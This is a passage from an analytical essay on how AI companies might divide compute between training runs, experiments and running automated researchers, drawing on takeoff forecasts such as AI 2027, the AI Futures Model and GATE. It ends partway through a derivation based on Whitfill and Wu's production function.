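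### Starting again from scratch

The model in the spreadsheet never restarts training, although the note's title refers to retraining from scratch. The first 100 days of training always count, and each improvement adds to them. This is reasonable for an improvement that a company can apply to existing weights, but a new architecture arranges the weights differently and would usually mean discarding the old training.

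Davidson mentions that the researcher Ege Erdil built a version of the model in which each new AI has to train from scratch, but he gives no results from it. The equations above can be used to roughly estimate the delay this requirement would cause. With half of the chips and no better researchers, the company takes about 91 days to make its algorithms four times as efficient. A new training run on the other half then needs 50 days to match the first model and 100 days in total to double its effective training compute. The better model therefore arrives around day 191, which is about as early as this fixed division permits. With cumulative training, the company reaches the same level by day 80, and its researchers improve throughout.

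The gap would be smaller under a more flexible plan, because this calculation leaves the training chips idle for the first three months, when they could be doing research. A company that trains from scratch has a strong reason to move chips between research and training, so a permanent 50/50 split would describe its behavior poorly. Its main decision is when to start a training run.

### How fast the assumed explosions are

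All of the spreadsheet cases accelerate faster than Davidson's own median. The headline comparison of 5 months with 16 uses $N = 3$, and every case has an $N$ below 5. The follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, takes $p$ to be between 0.15 and 0.6 and $r$ between 0.4 and 3.6. The lowest $N$ these estimates allow is 2.3, so the cases with $N$ of 2 and 1.5 fall outside the range. At the middle value of $p$, 0.3, $N$ can't go below 3.3 however large $r$ is. With that $p$ and the median $r$ of 1.2, $N$ is 20, and progress accelerates very slowly with or without retraining.

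The follow-up includes retraining as a variant of its main simulation, replacing $N$ with $N+1$ as in Davidson's theoretical argument. This barely changes the results. The chance that software alone compresses at least three years of recent AI progress into one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without it. For ten years of progress in one year, the chance is 19% with retraining and 17% without it.

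Retraining seems to help slightly because the variant also makes slowdowns milder. When progress slows, a company can use longer training runs to produce more capable models. Every simulated explosion eventually slows because the follow-up assumes that software has a limit and that returns to research fall as software approaches it. But the result is only weak evidence about lost research or the effect of a long first training run. The simulations' starting pace is already supposed to account for training time, and the variant changes only how that pace speeds up or slows down afterwards.

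That starting pace and the value of $p$ are largely guesses. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one commenter objected that the formal presentation could make readers think the evidence was stronger than it is. The author replied that the model is only four lines of code and that the paper states its uncertainty openly. Both points are fair, but the commenter's matters more for retraining, because one of the two numbers that make up $p$ is the 0.6 for duplicated work, and there is no good evidence for it, according to a footnote in the paper. When training runs get shorter, $p$ is also the size of the retraining penalty, so the follow-up's range for $p$ implies a delay of 15% to 60%.

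## AI 2027 and its successor model

Davidson kept the number of chips fixed and gave half of them to training. In the AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, the number of chips grows and the way they are divided between uses changes every few months. In *Compute Forecast*, Romeo Dean (2025) estimates how the scenario's fictional leading company would use its compute up to December 2027, starting from what he could find out about OpenAI. In his estimates, training runs fall from 40% of compute in 2024 to 20% in late 2027, while experiments rise from 4% to 35%. Running automated researchers never takes more than 6%.

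Dean considers his estimates of chip production fairly well informed. He calls the division of compute "a best guess not an informed forecast".

### Where the new chips go

Dean gives shares and a total for each period. Multiplying them gives the absolute amounts in brackets, in H100 equivalents:

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | First quarter of 2027 | Last quarter of 2027 | Growth since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
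| Training runs | 40% (100,000) | 40% (400,000) | 40% (1.6 million) | 30% (2.1 million) | 20% (3 million) | 30 times |
| Synthetic data | 20% (50,000) | 20% (200,000) | 20% (800,000) | 27% (1.9 million) | 22% (3.3 million) | 66 times |
| Experiments | 4% (10,000) | 5% (50,000) | 6% (240,000) | 14% (980,000) | 35% (5.3 million) | 525 times |
| Running automated researchers | 1% (2,500) | 3% (30,000) | 4% (160,000) | 6% (420,000) | 6% (900,000) | 360 times |
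| Serving customers | 33% (82,500) | 30% (300,000) | 28% (1.1 million) | 20% (1.4 million) | 13% (2 million) | 24 times |
| Monitoring AI output | 2% (5,000) | 2% (20,000) | 2% (80,000) | 3% (210,000) | 4% (600,000) | 120 times |
| Total | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million | 60 times |

The training share halves while the number of chips used for training grows thirtyfold. During 2027 the company gains 8 million H100 equivalents, of which experiments get 4.3 million and training gets 0.9 million. The company never has to move chips from training to research. If it still had only its early-2027 stock of 7 million and moved to the late-2027 shares, training would lose a third of its chips and experiments would grow 2.5 times instead of 5.4. Dean's forecast is therefore a guess about where a company would send new chips, which is easier to decide than how to divide a fixed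 stock.

He sends the chips to experiments because automation makes research labour plentiful, and a company with hundreds of thousands of AI researchers runs short of chips to test their ideas. He keeps the researchers' own share at 6% because running more of them would leave too few chips for experiments. The 6% rests on his judgement of where the bottleneck lies, not on a calculation. In 2024, by his figures, OpenAI used four times as much compute for experiments as for running AI on research tasks. The ratio falls to 1.5 in 2026, as the staff use more AI, then rises to almost six in late 2027.

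The 1% for 2024 is based on how much model output OpenAI's employees might have used. Dean estimates that 1,000 H100s could have produced 250 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) over the year. For 1,000 employees, that is about 16 minutes of model output each per working day. His table implies 2,500 chips, not 1,000, which suggests that the small shares are imprecise.

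Dean expects that by late 2027 the company will use 6% of its compute to run 600,000 copies of its AI, each producing 430 tokens a second. The company could also run fewer copies at higher speed. In his worked example, 1,000 of the inference chips he expects by then could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The faster option produces about a fifteenth as many tokens in total, but a company might want it for research in which each step has to wait for the one before.

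The 6% of compute that runs the automated researchers may not be available for training on short notice, because it comes from those inference chips. Dean assumes that the company designs the chips itself and that they have twice the memory bandwidth of an H100 for the same processing power. Bandwidth limits how fast a chip can run a model, but training depends more on processing power, so moving the chips to a training run would waste some of the bandwidth the company paid for.

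In every period, generating synthetic data takes far more compute than running the researchers. For 2024, Dean gives the example of GPT-4o generating 500 trillion tokens, of which a grading step keeps about one in 16. He expects the need for such data to grow with post-training. The share of compute for serving customers shrinks to 13% because he thinks the company would delay releasing its best models and use them for its own research.

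The share for monitoring is supposed to be one-twentieth of the combined shares for serving customers and running automated researchers. That gives about 1% for late 2027, but the table lists 4%, a difference equal to half the share for running researchers.

### Continuing to train one model

In Dean's forecast, the company does its last large pretraining run in 2026 and spends 2027 post-training that model. The model, called Agent-2 in the scenario, takes $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP to train between April 2026 and March 2027. Agent-3 adds $10^{28}$ FLOP by August, and Agent-4 another $10^{28}$ by December. Post-training makes up 60% of training compute in 2026 and 95% in late 2027.

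This is close to Davidson's spreadsheet, where each day of training adds to the days before it. The company never halts its research to retrain, and its automated researchers improve without waiting for a new model to be trained from scratch. Some deployment lag remains because half of Agent-4's raw training compute was used before March 2027, with the algorithms available then.

Dean writes in a footnote that training compute stays constant in absolute terms during 2027, partly because copying the model's weights to more sites would create security risks. The compute shares he gives imply that it rises from 2.1 million to 3 million H100 equivalents, though the discrepancy matters little for the overall forecast. The footnote also gives a reason for training's falling share that is unrelated to the value of research, since a company could keep spare chips out of its training run to protect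 the weights.

Dean expects the company's most intelligent AI to shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027, as algorithms become more efficient. Post-training alone can't explain this, because training the same network further doesn't remove parameters. The company would have to train smaller models to reproduce the large one's abilities, a technique called distillation. Dean expects distillation to have large effects but doesn't include a row for it in the budget.

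If a better architecture required new pretraining, the company would have little compute for it. In late 2027, pretraining gets 5% of training compute, or 150,000 H100 equivalents, down from an average of 640,000 in 2026. Dean's low training share thus depends on a company being able to add most of the year's improvements to an existing model, or to a much smaller copy of it.

### The 2024 baseline

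Dean puts training at 40% of total compute in 2024. Excluding the 35% used for serving customers and monitoring, that is 62% of research and development compute, compared with Denain and Wu's estimate of 9.6% for OpenAI's final training runs.

Most of the gap could come from different definitions of training. OpenAI classified $3 billion of its 2024 compute spending as training, about 44% of the total on Epoch AI's assumptions. That share is close to Dean's 40%, but the $3 billion is about six times what Epoch AI thinks the final runs cost. If Dean's category covers the same work as OpenAI's, it includes many trial runs and unreleased models.

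His description of the work doesn't quite fit this reading. He mentions one pretraining run on 100,000 H100s for four months and reinforcement learning on 100,000 H100s for two and a half months, a total of 650,000 chip-months. On his numbers, 40% of OpenAI's compute for the year would be 1.2 million chip-months. The runs he describes therefore account for 22% of all compute, or a third of research and development compute.

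The gap between a third and a tenth must come partly from different estimates of what the runs cost. At $2 per chip-hour, Dean's pretraining run alone would cost about $580 million, more than the $480 million that Epoch AI estimates for all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024, though Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5 is wide enough to include such a run. Dean's reinforcement learning would cost about another $370 million, whereas Epoch AI assumed that training a reasoning model added at most 30% to the compute of its base model.

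The choice of categories affects the forecast's main trend. Dean estimates that 44% of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to training and experiments together. Epoch AI's estimate implies that final runs took about 7% of all compute spending. If the rest of Dean's 44% was experimental, experiments already took about 37% in 2024, slightly more than he forecasts for late 2027. Some of the late-2027 training might be experimental too, so the comparison isn't exact. But a company may have much less room to move compute from training to experiments than the forecast rise from 4% to 35% suggests.

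Dean's forecast of the leading company's total compute has been more accurate than his forecast of how the company would divide it. He expected the company to use about 9% of the world's AI compute between July 2025 and February 2026, and Epoch AI later estimated OpenAI's share at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. He also expected the share of compute used to serve customers to fall from 33% to 30% in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it was about half that year, up from about a quarter of spending the year before.

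### A takeoff forecast with no charge for retraining

AI 2027's estimate of how fast the AI improves comes from a different document, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which assumes no growth in training compute. *Takeoff Forecast* starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimates the time needed to reach artificial superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

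AI 2027's definition of a superhuman coder includes a compute limit. The company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best coder. A company with 1,000 researchers would need 30,000 such agents. 5% of Dean's total for early 2027 is 350,000 H100 equivalents, or about 12 per agent. An equally skilled AI that needed 10% of the company's compute to run them wouldn't qualify.

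For each stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess how long human researchers would need to get there without AI, on a fixed supply of hardware. They then divide that time by a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up software progress:

| Starting point | Multiplier at that point | Human-only time to the next stage | Median date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) |
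| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

The multiplier rises gradually between stages. If it grows by a constant percentage for each unit of progress, research that would take humans four years takes just under five months as the multiplier rises from 5 to 25. The median in AI 2027's simulations is about four months, because the first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman researcher.

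The first multiplier reflects the scarcity of compute for experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only 5 times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to choose them.

The multiplier has no separate term for retraining. A multiplier of 5 means that one week with AI achieves what five weeks would achieve without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that better algorithms "can be almost immediately applied to train better AIs", unlike better chip designs, which take a long time to produce. Applying better algorithms is quick compared with building chips, but a training run of several months is long in a forecast whose stages last about four months.

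Dividing the human-only time also shortens any training it contains. If human researchers would have done several three-month training runs during their four years, cutting the four years to five months shrinks each run to about nine days. Algorithms might improve enough for a company to train that quickly, but it would have to use some of its efficiency gains to shorten runs instead of making models smarter. Davidson's sixth doubling was meant to account for this.

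Training compute does enter the forecast in one place. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 30% chance that a superhuman researcher would need more training compute than the superhuman coder did. Since they hold training compute fixed, researchers in that case would first have to find algorithms that make up the difference, which raises the human-only time from two years to about five. The forecast therefore adds time when a larger training run is needed, but adds none for repeating a run of the same size or for taking chips from research to do it.

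Davidson's results give a rough idea of how much this omission matters, though he derived them for a different model. The median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is 13 months. If this took 20% longer, the median date for superintelligence would move from April 2028 to about July 2028. If it took three times as long, as in his spreadsheets with a long first run, the date would move to the middle of 2030.

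The takeoff forecast and the compute forecast make different assumptions about how the company uses its compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a typical month in which most of the compute goes into one big training run, while Dean never gives training more than 40%. Kokotajlo and Lifland also rule out training a system with more computation than the superhuman coder took, yet Agent-4 has had twice as much as Agent-2. The order in which the team did the work may explain these differences. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland says that the team did much of the compute forecast early and used it directly in the scenario. He and his colleagues wrote the takeoff forecast later, mainly to explain their reasoning.

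### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its separate AI 2027 timelines and takeoff forecasts with a single model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which covers both the years before AI automates coding and the takeoff afterwards. It takes experiment compute as an input, which the earlier timelines model did not, and it lets the company's total compute grow during the takeoff. Adding experiment compute delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about a year. Other changes, mostly to how much early AI speeds up research, brought the total delay to about five years, from January 2027 to December 2031.

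The model divides compute in fixed percentages among training, experiments and automated coders. Two equations show what each part does. With $A$ again standing for the efficiency of the best algorithms,

$$E = C_{\text{train}} \times A, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} \times T \times X.$$

$E$ is effective compute, which determines how capable the AI is. $T$ is research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. $X$ is the rate at which the company completes experiments, and it depends on experiment compute and coding labour, neither of which can fully replace the other. More capable AI has better research taste, so increasing $E$ raises $T$ and speeds up the search for better algorithms.

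The first equation uses the best known algorithms, whereas a model with deployment lag would use those built into the AI now at work. As soon as someone finds an improvement, $E$ rises as if the company had already trained a new model with it. Training still reduces research, because the chips set aside for it never run experiments, but the company never waits for a training run to end. Davidson's spreadsheets seem to do the opposite, probably counting the lag but leaving out the lost research.

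Researcher compute matters less as the takeoff goes on. Once the company has plenty of automated coders, experiment compute limits the value of their work, and further progress depends mainly on research taste. Dean stopped at 6% for the same reason. Dean's late-2027 budget spends more than a fifth of compute on generating synthetic data, but the new model doesn't give this a separate share. It assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland thinks that modelling data separately would probably push the dates back a little.

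The new milestones still include compute budgets, but they are easier to meet. An automated coder must replace the company's human coders using at most 5% of the company's compute, and it no longer has to provide 30 times as many workers at 30 times the speed. A superhuman AI researcher gets another 1% for choosing experiments. This budget is smaller than the one for coding because AI companies now use less human labour to decide what to test than to code. These budgets define when an AI reaches a milestone, and how the model allocates compute is a separate assumption.

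Let $m$ be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of $E$. Once AI has fully automated research, progress accelerates through taste alone if $m$ is greater than $\beta$, so $m/\beta$ plays the same role as the returns to research, $r$. The median values appear to be 0.248 for $m$ and 0.315 for $\beta$, which gives a ratio of 0.79. At these values, each doubling of the speedup from AI takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations. Training share doesn't appear in the condition for acceleration, as it didn't in the simpler growth equation, but it does affect the speed of progress.

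With Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows an automated coder within a year, and 43% within three years. He raises these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, partly because the model leaves out the possibility that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

### Why the split is fixed

A reader asked in an online discussion why the model didn't assume that companies divide their compute optimally. One of its authors replied that the team had wanted more time to look into this but expected it to affect the results less than other things. He added that he had been unsure what "optimal" should mean and that an optimised split could make the equations harder to solve.

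In his example, a company that wants the highest effective compute at the end of the year does best to use every chip for experiments at first, then switch them all to training on a certain date. That date depends entirely on the deadline, and he thought that setting a series of deadlines would be unnatural. A company racing its competitors has no obvious date by which its model must be as good as possible.

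He also suggested averaging training compute over the year. The training budget would be the company's total compute, times the fraction of it in the main training cluster, times the fraction of the year that the cluster spends training new models. If half of the chips train for three months a year, the average is 12.5% of total compute. But a run uses the algorithms known when it starts, so its value depends on the company's earlier research. Choosing the size of the training cluster, the length of the run and the compute for experiments together looked like "a bit of a mess" to him.

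A narrower version of the problem does have a simple answer. Suppose that AI has automated all research, that total compute is fixed, and that the company wants algorithms to improve as fast as possible. In the model, doubling training compute raises taste by $m$ doublings, and doubling experiment compute raises the rate of experiments by some number $a$ of doublings. The best division gives training the fraction

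$$\frac{m}{m+a}$$

of the compute that training and experiments share. The model's default settings limit $a$ to 0.65 at most. With $m$ at 0.248, training should then get at least 28% of the shared compute, and 43% if $a$ is half as large. Dean's figures for late 2027 give it 36%.

This calculation still assumes that new algorithms reach the working AI immediately. With a lag, a chip used for training brings its benefit later than a chip used for experiments, and the company also has to choose when to start each training run. The calculation also leaves out the value of a more capable model outside research.

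The claim that other assumptions matter more is convincing for the date of full coding automation. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that a single parameter in the AI Futures Model could move that date from 2028 to 2049. The parameter controls whether each doubling of time horizon (the length of tasks an AI can complete) gets easier than the last. METR thinks time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value.

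The claim is weaker for the takeoff, where the amount of experiment compute directly limits progress. One of the guesses that most affect the model's results is how much research would slow with a tenth of the experiment compute. A company that moved chips from training to experiments would change the amount of experiment compute, which is the input that guess depends on.

### Changes in 2026

The model's forecast dates moved earlier during 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In August, the project changed the model and added ways to forecast coding automation from AI companies' revenue and from uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up people's work. METR had argued in February that direct measures such as uplift could give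 much narrower estimates than time horizon. The August changes moved the dates only slightly earlier. A further update on November 10 was titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

Compute allocation became more prominent in the group's policy work. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed several ways for the US government to slow the development of more capable AI. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all of their compute on running models, which would leave none for training or experiments.

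In November, the AI Futures Project published two posts on compute allocation within eight days. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* proposes slowing AI progress by changing how companies use their chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* presents disclosure as a first step. If the disclosures separated final training runs from trial runs, they would show whether experiments took closer to 4% or 37% of a leading company's compute.

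## GATE and other models that choose between training and running AI

Dean guessed how a company would divide its compute, and the AI Futures Model holds the division fixed. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy by Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea and colleagues, calculates the best division. In it, a planner decides at every moment how much compute to use for training AI and how much for running it. The AI in GATE works for the rest of the economy, and the best division could be different for AI that looks for better algorithms.

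### A planner for the world economy

GATE tracks seven quantities: the labour force, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, the stock of AI chips, the efficiency of new chips, the efficiency of software, total effective compute, and the size of the largest training run. The planner wants people to consume as much as possible over the long run, and counts distant consumption for less. Two rules govern the use of compute:

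$$D + \sum_i I_i \le C, \qquad \frac{dT}{dt} = D.$$

Here $C$ is the effective compute available, $D$ is the part used for training, $I_i$ is the part used to run AI on task $i$, and $T$ is the size of the largest training run.

Training compute adds permanently to $T$, while compute used to run AI is used only once. A larger $T$ lets AI do more kinds of tasks. GATE ranks tasks by difficulty, and above a threshold, each tenfold increase in $T$ automates the same additional share of them. The compute used to run AI determines how many "digital workers" do each automated task. The planner can also give a model tasks that are slightly too hard for it and let it think for longer. A model with a tenth of the training a task normally requires needs 10 to 100 times as much running compute to do it, and beyond some limit extra thinking stops helping.

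GATE adds up training over time, as Davidson's 2025 spreadsheets do. Erdil and his colleagues argue that this is realistic enough because training budgets grow so fast that the latest additions make up most of the total. If effective training compute grows tenfold a year, the last year accounts for 90% of the total. If the stock of chips is fixed and software efficiency doubles once a year, the last year accounts for only half, so the approximation is worse until software progress speeds up.

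Software research in GATE costs money but uses no chips, so no experiments compete with training for compute. The model also has no automated researchers. By the model's equations, once the largest training run is big enough for AI to do every human task without extra thinking, a larger run neither adds tasks nor reduces the compute needed to do them, so the planner should stop training altogether. A company with automated researchers could still benefit from more training, because a model better than any human researcher could find better algorithms sooner.

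### The reported 90% training share

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) says in a footnote that GATE puts 90% of compute into training in 2024 and 70% in 2028. Neither figure appears in the main text of the GATE paper. They may come from the interactive version, which charts the division of compute for the settings a user picks, but Kumar and Manning don't give any settings. The decline is plausible, since running AI becomes more valuable as it learns to do more tasks.

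Even if the figures are right, they describe the best split for a planner who can only train AI or run it. If all of OpenAI's research and development counts as training, training fell from about three quarters of the company's compute spending in 2024 to about half of its compute in 2025. That is already below the 70% that would be best for the planner in 2028.

To forecast how many AI models will exceed the size thresholds in government regulations, Kumar and Manning had to assume what share of compute goes to training. They chose 40% for 2025 and 2026 and 30% for 2027 and 2028. These numbers come from Dean's forecast, except that Kumar and Manning replaced his final 20% with 30% because they thought 20% reflected an aggressive scenario for AI automation. They apply the shares only to publicly released models, whereas Dean's training category includes models that a company keeps for itself.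 Denain and Wu estimate that publicly released models took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024.

### Why a company might spend equally on both

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024) estimates the share of compute for training more simply, without modelling the economy. Erdil starts from a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day. That is about 36 trillion a year. Models at the time trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one. A year of running AI therefore seemed to take about as much compute as training a model.

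Erdil thinks this is more than a coincidence. A company can often get the same performance with less training compute by using more compute to answer each question, or the reverse. Suppose ten times as much of one makes up for a tenth as much of the other. Performance then depends on the product $T \times I$, where $T$ is the compute used for training and $I$ is the compute used to run the model. If total compute is $B$, the product is $T(B-T)$, which is largest when $T = B/2$. A company that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for running its model could use 10 for each instead. The product would stay at 100, while total compute would fall from 101 to 20.

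If the two aren't equally effective, performance is $T^x I^y$. At the best split, a little more compute must help equally wherever it goes, so

$$\frac{x}{T} = \frac{y}{I}, \qquad \text{and training gets } \frac{x}{x+y} \text{ of the budget.}$$

With $x = 2$ and $y = 1$, ten times more training compute cuts the running compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 100, and training should get two thirds of the total. A company that split its compute equally would need only about 6% more to reach the same performance, so the exact split matters little unless the exponents are very different.

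The exponents depend on how a company makes the trade. Villalobos and Atkinson compared several techniques in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023). Dividing the ranges they found, on a logarithmic scale, gives the training share that each technique would imply:

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in running compute | Implied training share |
|---|---|---|---|
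| Training a smaller model on more data | 16-fold | 5-fold | 37% |
| Searching through possible moves, as in game-playing AI | 40-fold | 40-fold | 50% |
| Removing parts of a trained network | 10-fold | 10-fold | 50% |
| Generating many answers, when checking them is expensive | 10-fold | 28-fold | 59% |
| Generating many answers, when checking them is cheap | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 67% |

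None of these comes close to 90%. By Erdil's rule, training would get a 90% share only if ten times more training compute cut the running compute needed by a factor of a billion. The trade-off that GATE assumes would put training's share at 50% to 67%. If GATE does give 90% for 2024, the reason is probably that AI could do few tasks that year, which left little useful work for running compute and a strong reason to invest for later years.

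OpenAI's spending only loosely matches an equal split, though it is within the factor of ten that Erdil allows. In 2024, the company spent nearly four times as much on serving customers as on final training runs. If all research and development counts as training, it spent about three times as much on training as on serving customers. Erdil also acknowledges that a company may have already used up every way of saving on running costs, and that it has to guess future demand when it decides how much to train.

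### How many copies the training chips can run

In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, which he wrote in 2023, Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, worked out how many copies of a model its training chips could run once training ended. He assumed a model with $n$ parameters that trains on 20 tokens for each parameter, a ratio that researchers had found to make good use of training compute. Since training on a token costs as much as generating three, a cluster that trains the model in $t$ seconds can afterwards generate

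$$\frac{3 \times 20n}{t} = \frac{60n}{t} \text{ tokens per second.}$$

Under Finnveden's assumptions, a year of training on a quarter of the world's AI chips at the time would produce a model with 11 trillion parameters. The same chips could then generate about 23 million tokens a second, enough to run roughly 500,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each.

There are far fewer than 23 million human AI researchers, so if one token were worth as much as a second of a researcher's thinking, AI would already be doing much more research than people. Finnveden concludes that AI will overtake people in total research output while each token is still worth much less than that. With 23,000 human researchers, for example, AI would match their output if a token were worth a thousandth as much as a second of a researcher's thinking. He assumes that many weaker thinkers can make up for fewer good ones, which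 won't be true of every research problem. A reader later pointed out in a comment on the post that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 can use extra running compute to give better answers, whereas Finnveden had mostly imagined larger numbers of mediocre ones.

Finnveden writes that more expensive training leaves a company able to run more copies, which is true if the extra training compute comes from a bigger cluster. On a fixed cluster, more training leaves the company able to run fewer copies. Under his assumptions, training for four times as long produces a model with twice as many parameters, which needs twice as much compute per token. If the chips in his example trained for three months instead of a year, they could generate about 46 million tokens a second from a model half the size. Training a larger model on a fixed cluster therefore reduces research in two ways, because the run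 occupies the chips for longer and the chips support fewer automated researchers afterwards. Better algorithms can avoid the second loss if they improve the model without making it larger.

### Davidson's 2023 takeoff model

Before his note on retraining, Davidson built a larger model of how AI might automate the economy, in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He mainly wanted to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, and the median in his simulations was about three years. The report treats training, automated research and experiments separately, and includes the effect of AI research on later training runs, which GATE leaves out.

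The size of the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, computation per dollar, and spending on the run. AI's ability to automate tasks depends on this size. As AI does more of the research, software and chips improve faster, which makes the next run larger.

Davidson sets the compute shares by rules of thumb. Once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, companies and governments "wake up" to its value and start investing much more. The share of the world's AI compute that goes to the largest training run then triples each year until it reaches a cap. After a few years, the largest run uses about 10% of that compute. The share used to run AI on software research quickly rises to a cap of about 20%. The model has no such rule for experiments, but the physical compute available for them limits how much progress extra researchers can make. Davidson calls his treatment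 of investment "hacky" because nobody in the model chooses how much to invest by weighing costs against benefits.

Together, the two figures would give training a third of the compute it shares with automated researchers. But they refer to the whole world and to a single run, so they don't show how one company would divide its own chips. Davidson's takeoff is also fast partly because the training share rises, and a company with a fixed stock of chips can get that gain only once. A company that already uses 40% of its chips for training can make its runs at most 2.5 times larger by adding the rest.

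Davidson's model also lets compute for running AI substitute for compute for training it. An AI trained with a tenth of the compute needed for human-level work might still do that work by thinking 100 times as long. Davidson guesses that such substitution could make the training run needed for full automation 10 to 1,000 times smaller, and including it in the model brought full automation forward by about five years. He thought there would be plenty of compute to run AI because, on his best guesses, the world could run about 10 trillion human-level AIs by the time anyone could train one. That figure is based on a training requirement of $10^{36}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If training needed much less, there would be far fewer copies and less room for substitution. The model calculates automation from the current size of the largest training run and leaves out delays in putting new AI to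 work, though Davidson warns that repeating training runs of several months could slow progress.

### When the AI does research

Unlike compute used to answer customers' questions, compute used for research improves later training runs, because each improvement in algorithms makes every later chip-hour of training more productive. This seems to favour running researchers over training. But a better-trained model speeds up all the research that follows, which favours training.

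In a simple case the two effects cancel out. Suppose a company works in rounds of fixed length, and in each round it trains a model from scratch and then uses it for research. The amount of research in a round is proportional to $T^x I^y$. Only the algorithms carry over to the next round, and better algorithms are always an advantage, so the company should do as much research as possible in every round. To do that, it should give training $x/(x+y)$ of the compute, as in Erdil's argument.

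If training accumulates instead, the answer depends on whether progress is accelerating. Using $R = T^x I^y$ in the growth equation for algorithms, and letting each chip-hour of training count for more as algorithms improve, the split that reaches a distant goal soonest is

$$\frac{\text{compute for training}}{\text{compute for researchers}} = \frac{x}{y} \times \frac{1+\beta}{1+x\lambda}.$$

This holds once the effect of the starting model has faded and before the company has to prepare for a deadline. With $x$, $y$ and $\lambda$ all equal to 1, as in the equations reconstructed from Davidson's later spreadsheets, $\beta$ is $1/r$ and the shares are:

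| Returns to research, $r$ | Best training share |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 53% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

When progress accelerates, training done today soon becomes a small part of the total, so it is better to do somewhat more research first and train later with better algorithms. When progress slows, today's training stays useful for longer, which favors training sooner. Estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of one, so they don't settle which way to adjust the split. The adjustment is also small, since even at $r = 3$ the best share for training is only ten percentage points below an equal split.

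Nobody has measured the exponents for research, and they could change the split further. If the exponent is 0.3 for the number of automated researchers, as Forethought guesses, and 0.25 for effective training compute, as in the AI Futures Model, training gets about 45% of the compute it shares with automated researchers. However, these guesses come from models with different assumptions.

Extra thinking may also replace less training in research than in many customers' tasks. A computer can check a mathematical proof easily, but checking an idea for a better training method usually takes an experiment, which also uses compute. In Villalobos and Atkinson's comparison, the possible saving in training compute falls from 1,000-fold to 10-fold when checking takes a lot of compute. A company that had reached this limit would have to train a better model to make its automated researchers more capable,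 whatever the formula gave as the best share.

Training may have a further advantage. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Train once, deploy many*, argue that doubling compute more than doubles what AI produces, because a company can both train a more efficient model and run more copies of it. Doubling software efficiency on a fixed stock of chips should also more than double output, if the company retrains.

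All of these splits leave out compute for experiments. If research also scales with experiment compute to the power $z$, then in the model with fixed rounds the three uses should get compute in proportion to $x$, $y$ and $z$. With equal exponents, training would get a third of the total instead of half. This rule assumes more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. If it can't, the best shares will change as the number of automated researchers grows.

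## Experiments against automated researchers

The best way to divide the compute left after training between experiments and automated researchers depends on how well the researchers' thinking can replace experiments. A company whose AI researchers become 100 times as productive might need to give them nearly all of that compute or very little. Whitfill and Wu were the first to estimate how well thinking replaces experiments at AI companies, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, and their two methods gave opposite answers.

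### The best ratio

Whitfill and Wu use a production function that economists often apply to workers and machines. Let $K_E$ be experiment compute, $K_R$ researcher compute, and $b$ the amount of research work that automated researchers do per unit of compute. Research input, the $R$ of the growth equation, is then

$$R = \left[\gamma K_E^{\rho} + (1-\gamma)(bK_R)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

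The weight $\gamma$ reflects the importance of experiments, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs. Either input can largely replace the other if $\sigma$ is above 1, but the scarcer input limits output if $\sigma$ is below 1. When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the function becomes a product of the inputs raised to fixed exponents.

Whitfill and Wu take the amounts of compute as given, but the best division follows from their function in one step. A company gets the most research when an extra chip-hour would help equally in either use:

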